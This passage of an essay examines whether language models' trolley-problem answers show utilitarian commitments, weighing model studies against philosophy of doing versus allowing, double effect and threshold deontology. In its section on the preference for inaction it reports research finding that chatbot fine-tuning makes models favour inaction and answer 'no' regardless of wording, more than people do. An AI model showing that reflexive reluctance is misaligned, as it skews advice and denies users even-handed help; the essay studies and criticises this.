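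The range from 31% to 82% is weak evidence about whether the models have settled answers of their own, because a model that adopts the standpoint it is given is following instructions, like a student told to argue one side of a debate. The deontology result is more revealing. Under that framing, the models still pulled the lever 63% of the time, almost as often as with no framing, and the explanation conflicted with the answer in 14% of replies, compared with 5% under utilitarianism. Ding and colleagues describe cases in which the model was told never to harm innocents but still chose based on consequences.

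The study has other weaknesses as a test of premise 1. The researchers collected only one answer for each combination of model, scenario and framing, so the effect of framing can't be separated from random variation in any single combination. The framing percentages are averages over all 27 scenarios, so they don't show how consistently each model chose to divert the trolley in the standard case. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For example, the text puts public support for sacrificing yourself at 82%, but the table of human votes puts it at 38%.

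Much smaller changes overturned answers in a study from Saarland University. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's earlier experiment, which gave language models driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The original prompt called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", a version of Meta's Llama 2 small enough to run on a laptop chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

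Oh and Demberg also found that a habit of choosing one label could have produced those preferences. Takemoto's program had distributed the outcomes unevenly, so that choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and choosing "Case 2" did so in only 2,086. A model that always replied "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer saving more lives. After balancing the data, Oh and Demberg tested four models with 16 formats that varied the labels, the order, the punctuation and a few phrases. Llama 2 gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 0% of the dilemmas, a small Mistral model for 0.01%, a small Llama 3 model for 1.28%, and Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, for 12.61%.

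Those percentages are less damning than they look, because agreement across all 16 formats is a very strict standard. A model that gave its usual answer with 90% probability, independently in each format, would give that answer in all 16 only about 19% of the time (0.9 to the 16th power). The dilemmas also mix differences in age, sex, fitness and legal status with differences in number, so there may be many for which a model has no answer that it gives consistently. Oh and Demberg found that in scenarios that differed in only one of their main factors, Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent in saving more lives and in saving humans over pets. The two groups in the switch case differ only in number, so one would expect answers to it to be among the most stable.

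### How rarely models are undecided

A model can also give steady answers because it tends to be decisive about everything. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked nine language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent family members, and the models answered 14 such questions 60 times each. In an earlier study of people, an average of 17.31% of answers went against the majority choice. For the eight models in the published comparison, the average ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

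That comparison mixes disagreement among different people with variation in each model's repeated answers. One person who answered the questions 60 times might be just as consistent as Llama. The models' low figures do show that a model can return nearly the same verdict every time on a question that divides people.

A version with a third option, flipping a coin, measured indecision better. The models hardly ever chose the coin, though people often did. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, said in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University article, that people may choose it because they "don't want to accept agency". Dickerson and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning on human decisions made models express indecision more often, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

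In the Opper session, six models passed over the options that would have let them avoid a verdict on the switch case. This is only weak evidence that they found the case easy or hold a firm moral view about it, because models also pass up the chance to be undecided in questions about kidneys, where people often take it.

### The part that survives rewording

Most of these changes do not alter the verdict in favour of diverting. Nearly all the models divert when the prompt describes the scene, and o3-mini and o3 do so even when the meaning of "Yes" is reversed. The large Opper polls also described the scene, and even GPT-4o diverted every time with that kind of wording, so the polls' unanimity is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt or one draw. Premise 1 is close to true for the switch case described in the ordinary way, if "settled" means only that the verdict is stable.

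How often a model gives a verdict at all is much less stable, since it can change with the form of the question or from one week to the next. Most of the models in these tests were also less consistent about the footbridge than about the switch. GPT-4o was the exception, because it never endorsed pushing under any wording, while its verdict on the switch varied. A description of the scene was enough to move o3-mini from almost never endorsing pushing to usually endorsing it, so a poll that asked about the footbridge in only one wording could have reported either result.

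## The difference between doing harm and allowing it

In Opper's poll of 50 votes, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 both diverted the trolley, but only GLM 5.1 accepted that killing is morally different from letting die. A utilitarian has to agree with DeepSeek, because for a utilitarian a death is equally bad however it comes about. Premise 2, that only a utilitarian would divert the trolley, therefore depends partly on whether someone can accept the distinction and still divert it.

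The doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of attempts to analyse the distinction, introduces the doctrine with a mountain rescue. You are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the other two will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. But suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get through in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. Pushing it seems wrong, although one man dies and two live in both versions.

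If the doctrine is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and there should be an outcry at our failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and disease. The encyclopedia's entry argues that giving up the doctrine would force us to choose between two radical moralities. Either we may kill to protect our personal projects, just as we now let people die rather than give up those projects, or we must make constant sacrifices to save strangers.

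### Action, intention and the doctrine

People often confuse the distinction between doing and allowing harm with the one between acting and not acting. In *If This Is My Body*, Fiona Woollard (2013) uses a case from Jeff McMahan to separate the two distinctions. A man who needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement steals a wallet with enough cash to pay for it. The owner chases him and takes the wallet back, and the man becomes disfigured. The owner has acted, but he has only allowed the harm. In Foot's example, an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up seems to do harm without acting, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about such cases.

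The doctrine is also separate from the question of what a person intends, which is the concern of the doctrine of double effect. A driver who swerves into one pedestrian to avoid a crowd kills that pedestrian without intending the death. Someone who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. The definition of killing also doesn't make it worse than letting someone die. Most people accept killing in self-defence and are appalled by parents who let their children starve, and a definition that made killing worse would assume what defenders of the doctrine have to argue for.

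The switch case combines these distinctions, which makes the answers hard to interpret. Pulling the lever is an action that does harm, and leaving it alone is an inaction that allows harm. A model's refusal to pull the lever might reflect the doctrine, or just a bias toward leaving things as they are.

### What makes something a case of doing harm

Foot's account starts from the sequence of events that leads to a death. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a person does harm by starting such a sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. The American philosopher Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. He has let the neighbour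 die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left. The paper answers that the sequence has to be suitably independent of what the agent does, whenever it began. However, Foot never explained what kind of independence she needed.

Quinn proposed instead that an agent does harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm when that contribution is an inaction. Jonathan Bennett objected that this gives no principled way to tell actions from inactions. It doesn't explain, for instance, why pushing a boulder doesn't count as failing to leave it where it is.

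Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, considered drawing it by asking whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. This test works for most ordinary cases but fails when someone else is ready to do the killing. Frances Howard-Snyder imagined an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits, prepared to fire if the first hesitates. The victim would have died even if the first assassin had never existed, but the first assassin has plainly killed him.

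Despite their difficulties, all three accounts classify the bystander's options the same way. Turning the trolley is an action, and it starts the sequence of events that kills the person on the side track. If the bystander had never existed, that person would have lived and the five on the main track would have died. So the bystander has to choose between killing one and letting five die, and a defender of the doctrine needs to explain how the killing could be justified.

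### The bathtub and the objection from one pair of cases

James Rachels published the best-known argument against the doctrine in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in planning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. The cases are supposed to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. On his view, if most killings are worse than most failures to save, the reason must be something else, such as the motive.

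Philosophers have challenged both halves of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Hill denies that the cases match, because Jones can choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith cannot merely let him die. Hill adds a third man who finds the boy drowning and decides to kill him rather than wait. This man seems worse than the other two, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are moral equals even as Rachels describes them. She thinks that if killing one of them could bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

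Kagan's objection applies even if Rachels is right about the bathtub. To generalize from one pair of cases, Rachels has to assume that a morally relevant factor makes a difference wherever it appears. Kagan traces this to what he calls the Additive Assumption, the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. But the contributions might instead multiply, or combine in some other way. Salt improves soup but ruins tea, so tasting it in only one of them would be a poor guide to its effects. The same objection counts against defenders of the doctrine who rely on a single pair, such as the two boulder cases.

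Quinn's reply to Rachels is more damaging because it grants Rachels's verdict on Smith and Jones. Quinn took the doctrine to be about how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. He compared two rights of privacy. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out ordinary citizens, since the police can, for example, get a warrant. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by an ordinary citizen. Smith and Jones have no justification, so it is no surprise that they seem equally wicked. Testing the doctrine requires a case where there is a substantial reason to cause the death, such as saving five lives.

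### Rights and what belongs to a person

Quinn argues for the doctrine from the claim that a person's body belongs to that person. A right against being harmed gives the owner a special say in what happens to it. If anyone could damage it whenever this would prevent greater harm to others, the owner's interests would count no more than anybody else's, and the body would in effect be common property.

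Howard-Snyder pointed out that Quinn may have shown that people need some protection, but not why it should be a prohibition on doing harm. Other restrictions might also give each person some control over their own body. Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition, which happens when someone else's actions or needs intrude on what is yours. If others could use your car whenever it was for the best, it would not really be your car. The prohibition on doing harm keeps other people's actions from intruding on what is yours, and your freedom to withhold help when helping would demand a lot of you keeps their needs from intruding.

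This defence requires her to show that doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim. She adapts Foot's idea of a sequence. An agent does harm if some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition, but ownership can change this. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob, who urgently needs to get to hospital, drives away a parked car that would have stopped it. Bob makes the same movements whoever owns the car, but if it is his, he has only declined to let Victor keep using it as a shield. If it is Victor's, Bob has taken away Victor's own protection and has done him harm.

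Woollard concludes that anyone who rejects the doctrine must accept that nothing genuinely belongs to a person, even his own body. Some utilitarians would accept that, or would say that rules about bodies and property are worth having because of their results. Her classification of the two car cases also assumes agreement about who owns what, so it will be less persuasive to someone who doubts that ownership has such moral importance. She says that something can belong to you even if others may take it in certain situations, as long as they may not take it whenever that would be for the best. On this view, a person could have a strong right not to be killed, and five other lives might still be enough to override it.

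### What the bystander does to the doctrine

Foot used the doctrine to explain her two cases. The driver will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so he should kill as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be killing one person to avoid letting five die. This explanation fails for Thomson's bystander, who also must choose between killing one person and letting five die, because most people give the same answer for him as for the driver.

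The doctrine of doing and allowing cannot explain the trolley verdicts by itself, but it may still be true, since harm that is harder to justify may still be justifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating whether the doctrine is true and whether it explains the verdicts as separate questions. Even if the doctrine is true, its defenders still have to explain why the bystander may kill one person to save five when this is normally forbidden, or else show that he may not.

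In 2008, Thomson argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the stranger. She gave him a third option, turning it onto himself, and observed that few of us would take it. But if you would not give up your own life for the five, she argued, you may not give up a stranger's, just as you may not steal somebody's wallet to make a donation that you would not make from your own. She thought that turning the trolley onto the stranger remains wrong even when the bystander cannot turn it onto himself. If she is right, the bystander case is no longer a counterexample to Foot's explanation, under which the driver may turn the tram but the bystander, like the judge, may not kill one person to save five.

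William FitzPatrick replied in 2009 that the comparison with theft fails. We already know that stealing is wrong except in exceptional cases, and a thief's reluctance to donate his own money does not make his case exceptional. The trolley case is exceptional, which is why philosophers have spent so long on it. He also argued that you cannot be morally required to give up your life, but that the reasons for limiting the number of deaths remain just as strong, so you may act on them even if you would not die for them. One weakness in his reply is that the stranger presumably could not be morally required to give up his life either, and he is the one who dies.

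Derek Parfit went further and used the bystander case against the doctrine. In 2017 he argued that the fact that a threat is heading towards one group rather than another gives us no reason not to redirect it. Kamm answered with a case in which five people are on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it should not matter what the bystander does, since five people die either way. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone. So if he may turn it when only one person is on the side track, he may do so despite the moral difference between killing and letting die.

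A consequentialist can reply that pulling a lever takes effort and might go wrong, which is enough to break a tie. That reply works only for exact ties. If turning the trolley from five people onto five others would also spare somebody a broken leg, a consequentialist should turn it, because the leg matters far more than the effort of pulling a lever. Anybody who still thinks it would be wrong to kill five people for that small improvement is counting the killing itself as a reason not to turn the trolley.

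### Why five against one is the wrong question

A simple model shows how little the standard question reveals about the doctrine. Let each death the bystander allows count as 1 and each death he causes count as *w*, where *w* is 1 for a utilitarian and higher for somebody who accepts the doctrine. If there are *n* people on the main track and *m* on the side track, the deaths count as *w* × *m* if he diverts the trolley and *n* if he doesn't, so he should divert it if *w* is less than *n*/*m*.

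Someone who finds killing *w* times as hard to justify as letting die will divert the trolley from five people towards one if *w* is below 5. A person whose *w* is 4 will therefore divert it, just as a utilitarian will. With four people on the side track, the limit falls to 5/4, or 1.25. With five on each track, only someone who finds killing easier to justify than letting die has a reason to divert, and a utilitarian is indifferent.

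| Weight on harm done | Five onto one | Five onto four | Five onto five |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 (utilitarian) | Divert | Divert | Indifferent |
| *w* = 1.2 | Divert | Divert | Leave it |
| *w* = 3 | Divert | Leave it | Leave it |
| *w* = 10 | Leave it | Leave it | Leave it |

The standard question separates only the last row from the others. Even 50 "Yes" votes out of 50 would show only that every voter's *w* was below 5. Kamm's case is the most sensitive, but a forced choice would make the answers ambiguous. A respondent with *w* = 1 would rate the two options as equal and, having to pick one, might well pick the same one as somebody who accepts the doctrine. The question would need to ask whether turning the trolley is permissible, or offer "it makes no difference" as an answer.

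The model can mislead, however, because it treats a right as a number that multiplies a death. Thomson's claim that rights trump utilities does not suggest such an exchange rate. Kagan's doubt about adding up moral factors applies here too, and Kamm defends a Principle of Contextual Interaction, under which a property can have different effects in different settings. The problem is clearest in the footbridge case, where pushing the man, like pulling the lever, causes one death and prevents five. A person with a single *w* below 5 should therefore be as willing to push him as to pull the lever. Many people do one and not the other, as did GPT-4o when Himmelreich described the scene in full, and no value of *w* fits that pattern. The model is useful for showing which views an answer fails to rule out, but it would be a mistake to infer a person's or a machine's actual *w* from a single vote.

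### Five against four, and oneself

Opper's *Oh no! A trolley is heading towards 5 people* gives models the more demanding version, in which pulling the lever kills four people instead of five. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 all pulled it. Taken at face value, their answers put every *w* below 1.25, which would make killing someone less than a quarter worse than letting someone die. But Kimi K2.5 wrote that the distinction between action and omission "carries moral weight". GPT-5.4 wrote that "One person still dies either way", although at least four do. It may have carried that sentence over from the standard case.

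Five votes are very few, but Ding and colleagues got the same result from more models. Their scenarios also include five against four, and every model in their table of choices diverted. These models may reject the doctrine almost entirely, as utilitarians do, but they could instead be following a simpler rule for levers, such as turning the trolley wherever it will hit fewer people. In the online game, most human votes were also for diverting onto four people (68% of about 14.6 million, compared with 73% for diverting onto one). If *w* guided those votes, over two thirds of them came from people who see almost no difference between killing and letting die. It seems more likely that many of these people were following the simpler rule, while still thinking it worse to kill for money than to withhold a donation.

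In another small poll on Opper's site, the lever sends the trolley towards "yourself", and the same five models all pulled it. On the game site, only 38% of votes were for self-sacrifice. If the two sets of voters were similar, at least 35% of them (73% minus 38%) would turn the trolley onto a stranger but not onto themselves. Thomson addressed her 2008 argument to such people. Going by their answers, the models would be exempt from it, though a chatbot gives up nothing by claiming that it would die for five strangers.

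The self-sacrifice poll does not measure the doctrine, because people do not violate their own rights by choosing to die for others. The models' explanations are more interesting than their votes. GPT-5.4 wrote that self-sacrifice "avoids treating another uninvolved person as expendable", and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it removes the most difficult objection to pulling the lever. A utilitarian would see no such objection, because on that view one person's death is as bad as another's. A poll with all three of Thomson's options would be a better test, because a utilitarian has no basic reason to prefer dying to killing the stranger, but somebody who gives those explanations does.

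### The preference for inaction

Other research seems to show the opposite. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this kind of preference omission bias.

Study 1 compared a representative sample of 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's material as 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. The models leaned towards inaction in the moral dilemmas, whether or not acting would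 have broken a moral rule.

In study 2, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that logically equivalent questions needed opposite answers. The preference for inaction appeared again, and most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Both biases recurred in study 3, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for the bias toward "no". Reversing the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

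Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. One was only pretrained, one was fine-tuned as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. This is good evidence that chatbot fine-tuning caused them in this case, though it comes from a single family of models.

The most striking result came from questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that benefits many people. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. This large effect is hard to interpret as support for the doctrine of doing and allowing. Someone who quits a useful job withdraws help, which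 usually counts as allowing harm by acting, like taking back the wallet. A model that is reluctant to recommend quitting prefers inaction, which is different from thinking that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

### A larger test, and an older one

Cheung and colleagues used 13 pairs of moral dilemmas. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *OMIT the Action* that this is too few for reliable estimates, and test eight models on 218 pairs. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The agent decides whether to tell the friend to go ahead in the first version, and whether to intervene to stop the friend in the second. Answering "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which the researchers count as omission bias.

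The rate of such double "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. In each of the three model families tested in two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash more often answered "yes" to both questions, doing so in 22.7% of pairs. These rates are not estimates for moral questions in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed. The models' average was about 30% on those scenarios, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full set. The test also cannot separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions of every pair.

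Calling the double "no" a bias also takes a side in the argument about the doctrine. Suppose the trolley is heading for five people and could be turned onto four, and then suppose the positions are reversed. A utilitarian wants the four to die in both versions. Anybody whose *w* is above 1.25 will leave the trolley alone both times, and would count as biased despite applying one principle consistently. Kamm thinks leaving it alone is morally required when the numbers are equal. Nobody has a comparable defence for changing advice when the question is reworded from "Do you leave?" to "Do you stay?", so the tendency to answer "no" is the clearer fault.

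In an earlier study, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) varied doing and allowing more directly. They had GPT-4 fill in templates for short stories so that they could change one feature at a time: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the main character caused it or failed to prevent it. In one story, an architect named Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of a place they love. In the omission version, her colleague does the renovation and Noor does not stop it. One hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated how permissible the behaviour was in ten such scenarios, with eight versions of each.

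Both people and models were more critical when the harm was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Whether the character acted or allowed the harm made no clear difference to either model's ratings. The researchers had predicted that people would judge acting more harshly, but in their table people rated it slightly more permissible, by an estimated 0.08 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15), although the paper's text reports no credible effect.

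This result is weak evidence against the doctrine, in people or in machines. The researchers used mild harms because they had found that severe ones could mask other effects, but few people have firm principles about harms as minor as disappointing park users. Every omission in the study was also a failure to stop another person, which may seem different from letting a trolley run on. Both models are long out of date. The study does show that a model can distinguish means from side effects without giving special importance to acting, so a researcher who finds one kind of sensitivity cannot assume the other.

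### Whether the findings fit together

Models that divert a trolley from five people onto four seem inclined to act, while those that nearly always recommend staying in a job seem inclined not to. The newer models in the Opper polls could explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because GPT-4o is in both groups. It was one of the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested, and it diverted the trolley every time Himmelreich described the scene. GPT-4o-mini answered "no" to both questions in 45% of Lee and colleagues' pairs, yet it diverted the trolley in nearly all its replies to most of Himmelreich's wordings.

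The format of the questions accounts for some of the difference. Opper's small polls offered "Pull the lever" and "Do nothing", so a habit of answering "no" could not affect them. But the poll of 50 votes did use "Yes" and "No", and none of the votes were "No", so the subject of the question must matter too. A trolley problem states exactly who will die on each track and gives the bystander nothing else to consider. A question about assisted suicide or a friend's misconduct leaves out most of the facts, so an adviser can sensibly recommend caution. Developers may well train chatbots to be careful with such questions, which would fit what Cheung and colleagues found in the fine-tuned Llama.

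When Lee and colleagues prompted models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no, double "no" answers became less common, though double "yes" answers sometimes increased. The trolley problem may have a similar effect without extra prompting because it is so closely associated with moral theory, and the poll of 50 explicitly asked for an ethical framework. No study has compared these explanations on the same models. A comparison would need many matched dilemmas and would benefit from a statistical model that separates a preference for inaction from respect for moral norms.

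The findings are hard to reconcile with a single weight on harm done, whatever explains them. A *w* close to 1 fits the models' answers in the lever case but predicts no special preference for inaction in the other dilemmas. A high *w* might account for some of the reluctance in those dilemmas, but it would have kept the models from diverting the trolley onto four people. This counts against premise 3 as well as premise 2, because someone who knew only the trolley votes would have predicted much more willingness to act than Cheung and colleagues found.

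### "Inaction is still a choice"

Models' explanations often address the doctrine in a single sentence. In Opper's five-against-four poll, GPT-5.4 wrote that doing nothing "is still a choice", and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 put it similarly. Singh and colleagues relied on a version of this point when they scored refusals as decisions to do nothing, on the grounds that inaction has foreseeable consequences. That is reasonable for a bystander at a lever, but no one is harmed when a chatbot declines to answer a hypothetical question.

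The claim is true of the bystander, and it refutes the excuse that someone who does nothing cannot be responsible for the result. Defenders of the doctrine do not rely on that excuse. They agree that a person who allows harm could have prevented it, and anyone would call Rachels's Jones murderous. They claim that allowing harm takes less to justify than doing it. For example, the driver in the mountain rescue chooses to leave Charlie in the boulder's path, knowing that Charlie will die, and still does nothing wrong.

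"Inaction is a choice" implies "pull the lever" only if both choices must meet the same standard of justification, and the doctrine denies that they must. Claude Opus 4.6 did assert that they must when it called the distinction between killing and letting die "morally dubious" where there is a clear opportunity to reduce harm, but its only argument was to repeat that inaction has consequences. Leaving the man on the footbridge is also a choice, and it also results in five deaths, yet most of the models that Singh and colleagues tested usually left him there.

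## Why people who are not utilitarians also divert

A person can think killing is worse than letting die and still divert the trolley, which makes premise 2 doubtful. But counting killing as worse by some fixed amount doesn't explain why so many people who would divert the trolley would not push the man off the footbridge. Philosophers who reject utilitarianism have therefore looked for what makes killing in the switch case easier to justify than most killing. Some point out that the one death is only a side effect, and others that the bystander redirects a danger that already exists. A simpler view is that saving five lives is enough to override the duty not to kill.

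### Side effects and means

Philosophers usually trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that killing an attacker is permissible if the defender aims only to save his own life. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act with both a good and a bad effect on three conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect as a goal or as a means, and the good effect must be important enough to make up for the bad one. Because of the third condition, people who accept the doctrine, like utilitarians, consider how many people would die.

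One way to test whether a harm is a means is to ask whether the plan would still work if the victim disappeared just in time. If the workman on the side track vanished, the bystander's plan would still work and nobody would die. The footbridge plan would fail without the man, because nothing else can stop the trolley. The doctrine permits throwing the switch but forbids pushing the man, because that rescue depends on the trolley hitting him.

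The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Foot saw that her pair of cases might lead someone to accept double effect. The judge needs the innocent man to die, since only an execution will satisfy the rioters, while the tram driver would be delighted if the one man escaped. Double effect also explains Thomson's bystander case better than Foot's own account does, because it depends only on the role the one death plays in the plan, which is the same for the bystander as for the driver.

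Ordinary people's judgments also reflect this distinction. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) gave 659 people from Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada stories in which one person's death saves five. Both Russian and Western participants judged harm less permissible when it was a means rather than a side effect, when it resulted from action rather than omission, and when it involved physical contact. A utilitarian would not give any of these features weight in itself.

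### Why the loop case is trouble for double effect

In the loop case, if the man on the side track vanished, the trolley would come round and kill the five. By the same test, hitting him is a means of saving the five, so double effect seems to forbid diverting the trolley, just as it forbids pushing the man off the footbridge. Yet Thomson thought the bystander may divert it, and most people who answer the question agree.

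A defender of the doctrine can accept the result and say that most people are wrong about the loop. But the defender must then also accept that whether the bystander may kill the one man depends on a stretch of rail behind him that the trolley never reaches.

Another defence is that the bystander intends only for the trolley to hit the man, and would be glad if he survived. But someone who pushes the man off the footbridge could say the same, since they need only a heavy object on the track. If this argument justifies diverting the trolley in the loop case, it also justifies the push, and the doctrine no longer explains the difference it was meant to explain.

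Frances Kamm has a more careful reply, which separates doing something *in order to* bring about an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. In her example, a host gives a party so that everyone can have fun, but would not give it if she had to clean up alone. She goes ahead because she expects her grateful guests to help, but their help is not the purpose of the party. Similarly, the bystander turns the trolley to keep it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new danger, that it will come round the loop and hit them from behind, and he goes ahead because he knows that the man's body will prevent this. Pushing the man off the footbridge has no such first step, so Kamm's distinction doesn't justify it. Her reply depends on dividing the rescue into two parts, however, and a bystander who sees it as a single plan to stop the trolley may seem to be using the man after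 all.

### Redirecting a threat that already exists

Thomson's own explanation in 1985 relied on what the bystander does, not on what he intends. She argued that he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one person instead, and that he does it by throwing a switch, which does not itself violate anyone's rights. Someone who pushes a man off a bridge violates the man's rights by pushing him, and does nothing to redirect the trolley.

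This principle gives the common answers in all three cases. It permits diverting at the switch and in the loop, because both involve turning the trolley, and it forbids pushing. It also fits Foot's medical example, in which doctors may not kill somebody to make a serum that would cure five patients, because killing him would not move their disease onto him.

It is hard to explain why redirection should matter so much. The man on the side track was in no danger until the bystander acted, and it may not matter to him that the trolley was already moving. Parfit thought that the direction of a threat gives us no reason to leave it alone, but someone who agrees with him about trolleys could still think that killing is generally worse than letting die. Redirected threats could be an exception in which only the number of deaths matters.

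The polls in which every model turned the trolley from five people onto four are consistent with at least two views. If someone always counts harm they do as a fixed multiple of harm they allow, that multiple must be below 1.25 to permit this choice, which is close to utilitarianism. A person who treats redirected threats as an exception could also turn the trolley, while still thinking it very wrong to kill four patients for their organs to save five.

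### When enough lives are at stake

Many people who believe in a duty not to kill doubt that it holds whatever the consequences. They would think it permissible to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save a million. According to this view, which philosophers call threshold deontology, the duty holds only until the number of lives at stake reaches some threshold.

The view's verdicts depend on where the threshold is. If five lives are enough, it permits diverting the trolley in the switch and loop cases and pushing the man. If it takes a thousand, it forbids all three. A single threshold therefore can't produce the common answers, but two thresholds can. Suppose it takes three lives to justify killing somebody as a side effect and a hundred to justify killing him as a means. Someone with these thresholds would throw the switch to save five people, but would push the man only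 to save at least a hundred.

Critics object that any exact threshold is arbitrary, since it is hard to see why 100 lives should justify what 99 do not. Even if the objection succeeds, many people seem to hold some version of the threshold view, and they can divert the trolley without being utilitarians.

### The theories and the cases

The table compares these views with utilitarianism and with an absolute ban on killing. It assumes that nothing matters except who dies and how.

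| View | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Required | Required | Required |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden, unless a reply like Kamm's works | Forbidden |
| Redirecting an existing threat | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Threshold that five lives reach | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Threshold that five lives do not reach | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
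| Absolute ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A "Yes" at the switch rules out only the last two rows, along with the position Thomson reached in 2008. In a forced choice, "required" and "permitted" usually both become "Yes", so the answer doesn't distinguish the first row from the next three.

The loop case separates the redirection principle from the plain form of double effect, and the footbridge case separates both from utilitarianism. None of the three cases separates a utilitarian from someone who thinks killing one person is justified only if it saves at least five. If there are two people on the main track and one on the side track, the utilitarian must still divert, but the person with the threshold must not.

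### What people answer

In the Moral Machine's Classic mode, 81% of respondents diverted the trolley, but only 51% of the same people pushed the man. So at least 30% of respondents (81 minus 51) diverted but did not push, which is at least 37% of those who diverted. If premise 2 were true of people, everyone who diverted would be a utilitarian, but a utilitarian who cares only about the number of deaths would also push.

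In the loop case, 72% diverted, which is between the 81% for the switch and the 51% for the footbridge but closer to the switch. The loop figure would match the footbridge if everyone followed double effect in its plain form, and the switch if everyone followed the redirection principle. The drop from 81% to 72% suggests that some people treat the loop death as a means. The larger drop from 72% to 51% is harder to interpret, because pushing the man both uses physical force against him and leaves the trolley's course unchanged.

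Awad and colleagues found that countries differed in how much they endorsed each sacrifice, most of all in the footbridge case. Among countries with large samples, the gap between switch and loop looked much the same, but the gap between loop and footbridge varied more. Americans were among the Western respondents most willing to sacrifice one person, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia, so studies that compare only these countries may exaggerate the difference between East and West.

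*Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, by Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues, gives separate rates from the same dataset for six nationalities. How often people of a given nationality diverted in the switch case was evidently a poor guide to how often they pushed the man off the bridge. The French were the most likely of the six to divert, at 90.5%, but only 46.3% of them pushed. Americans diverted slightly less often (86.3%) and pushed more often (55.2%).

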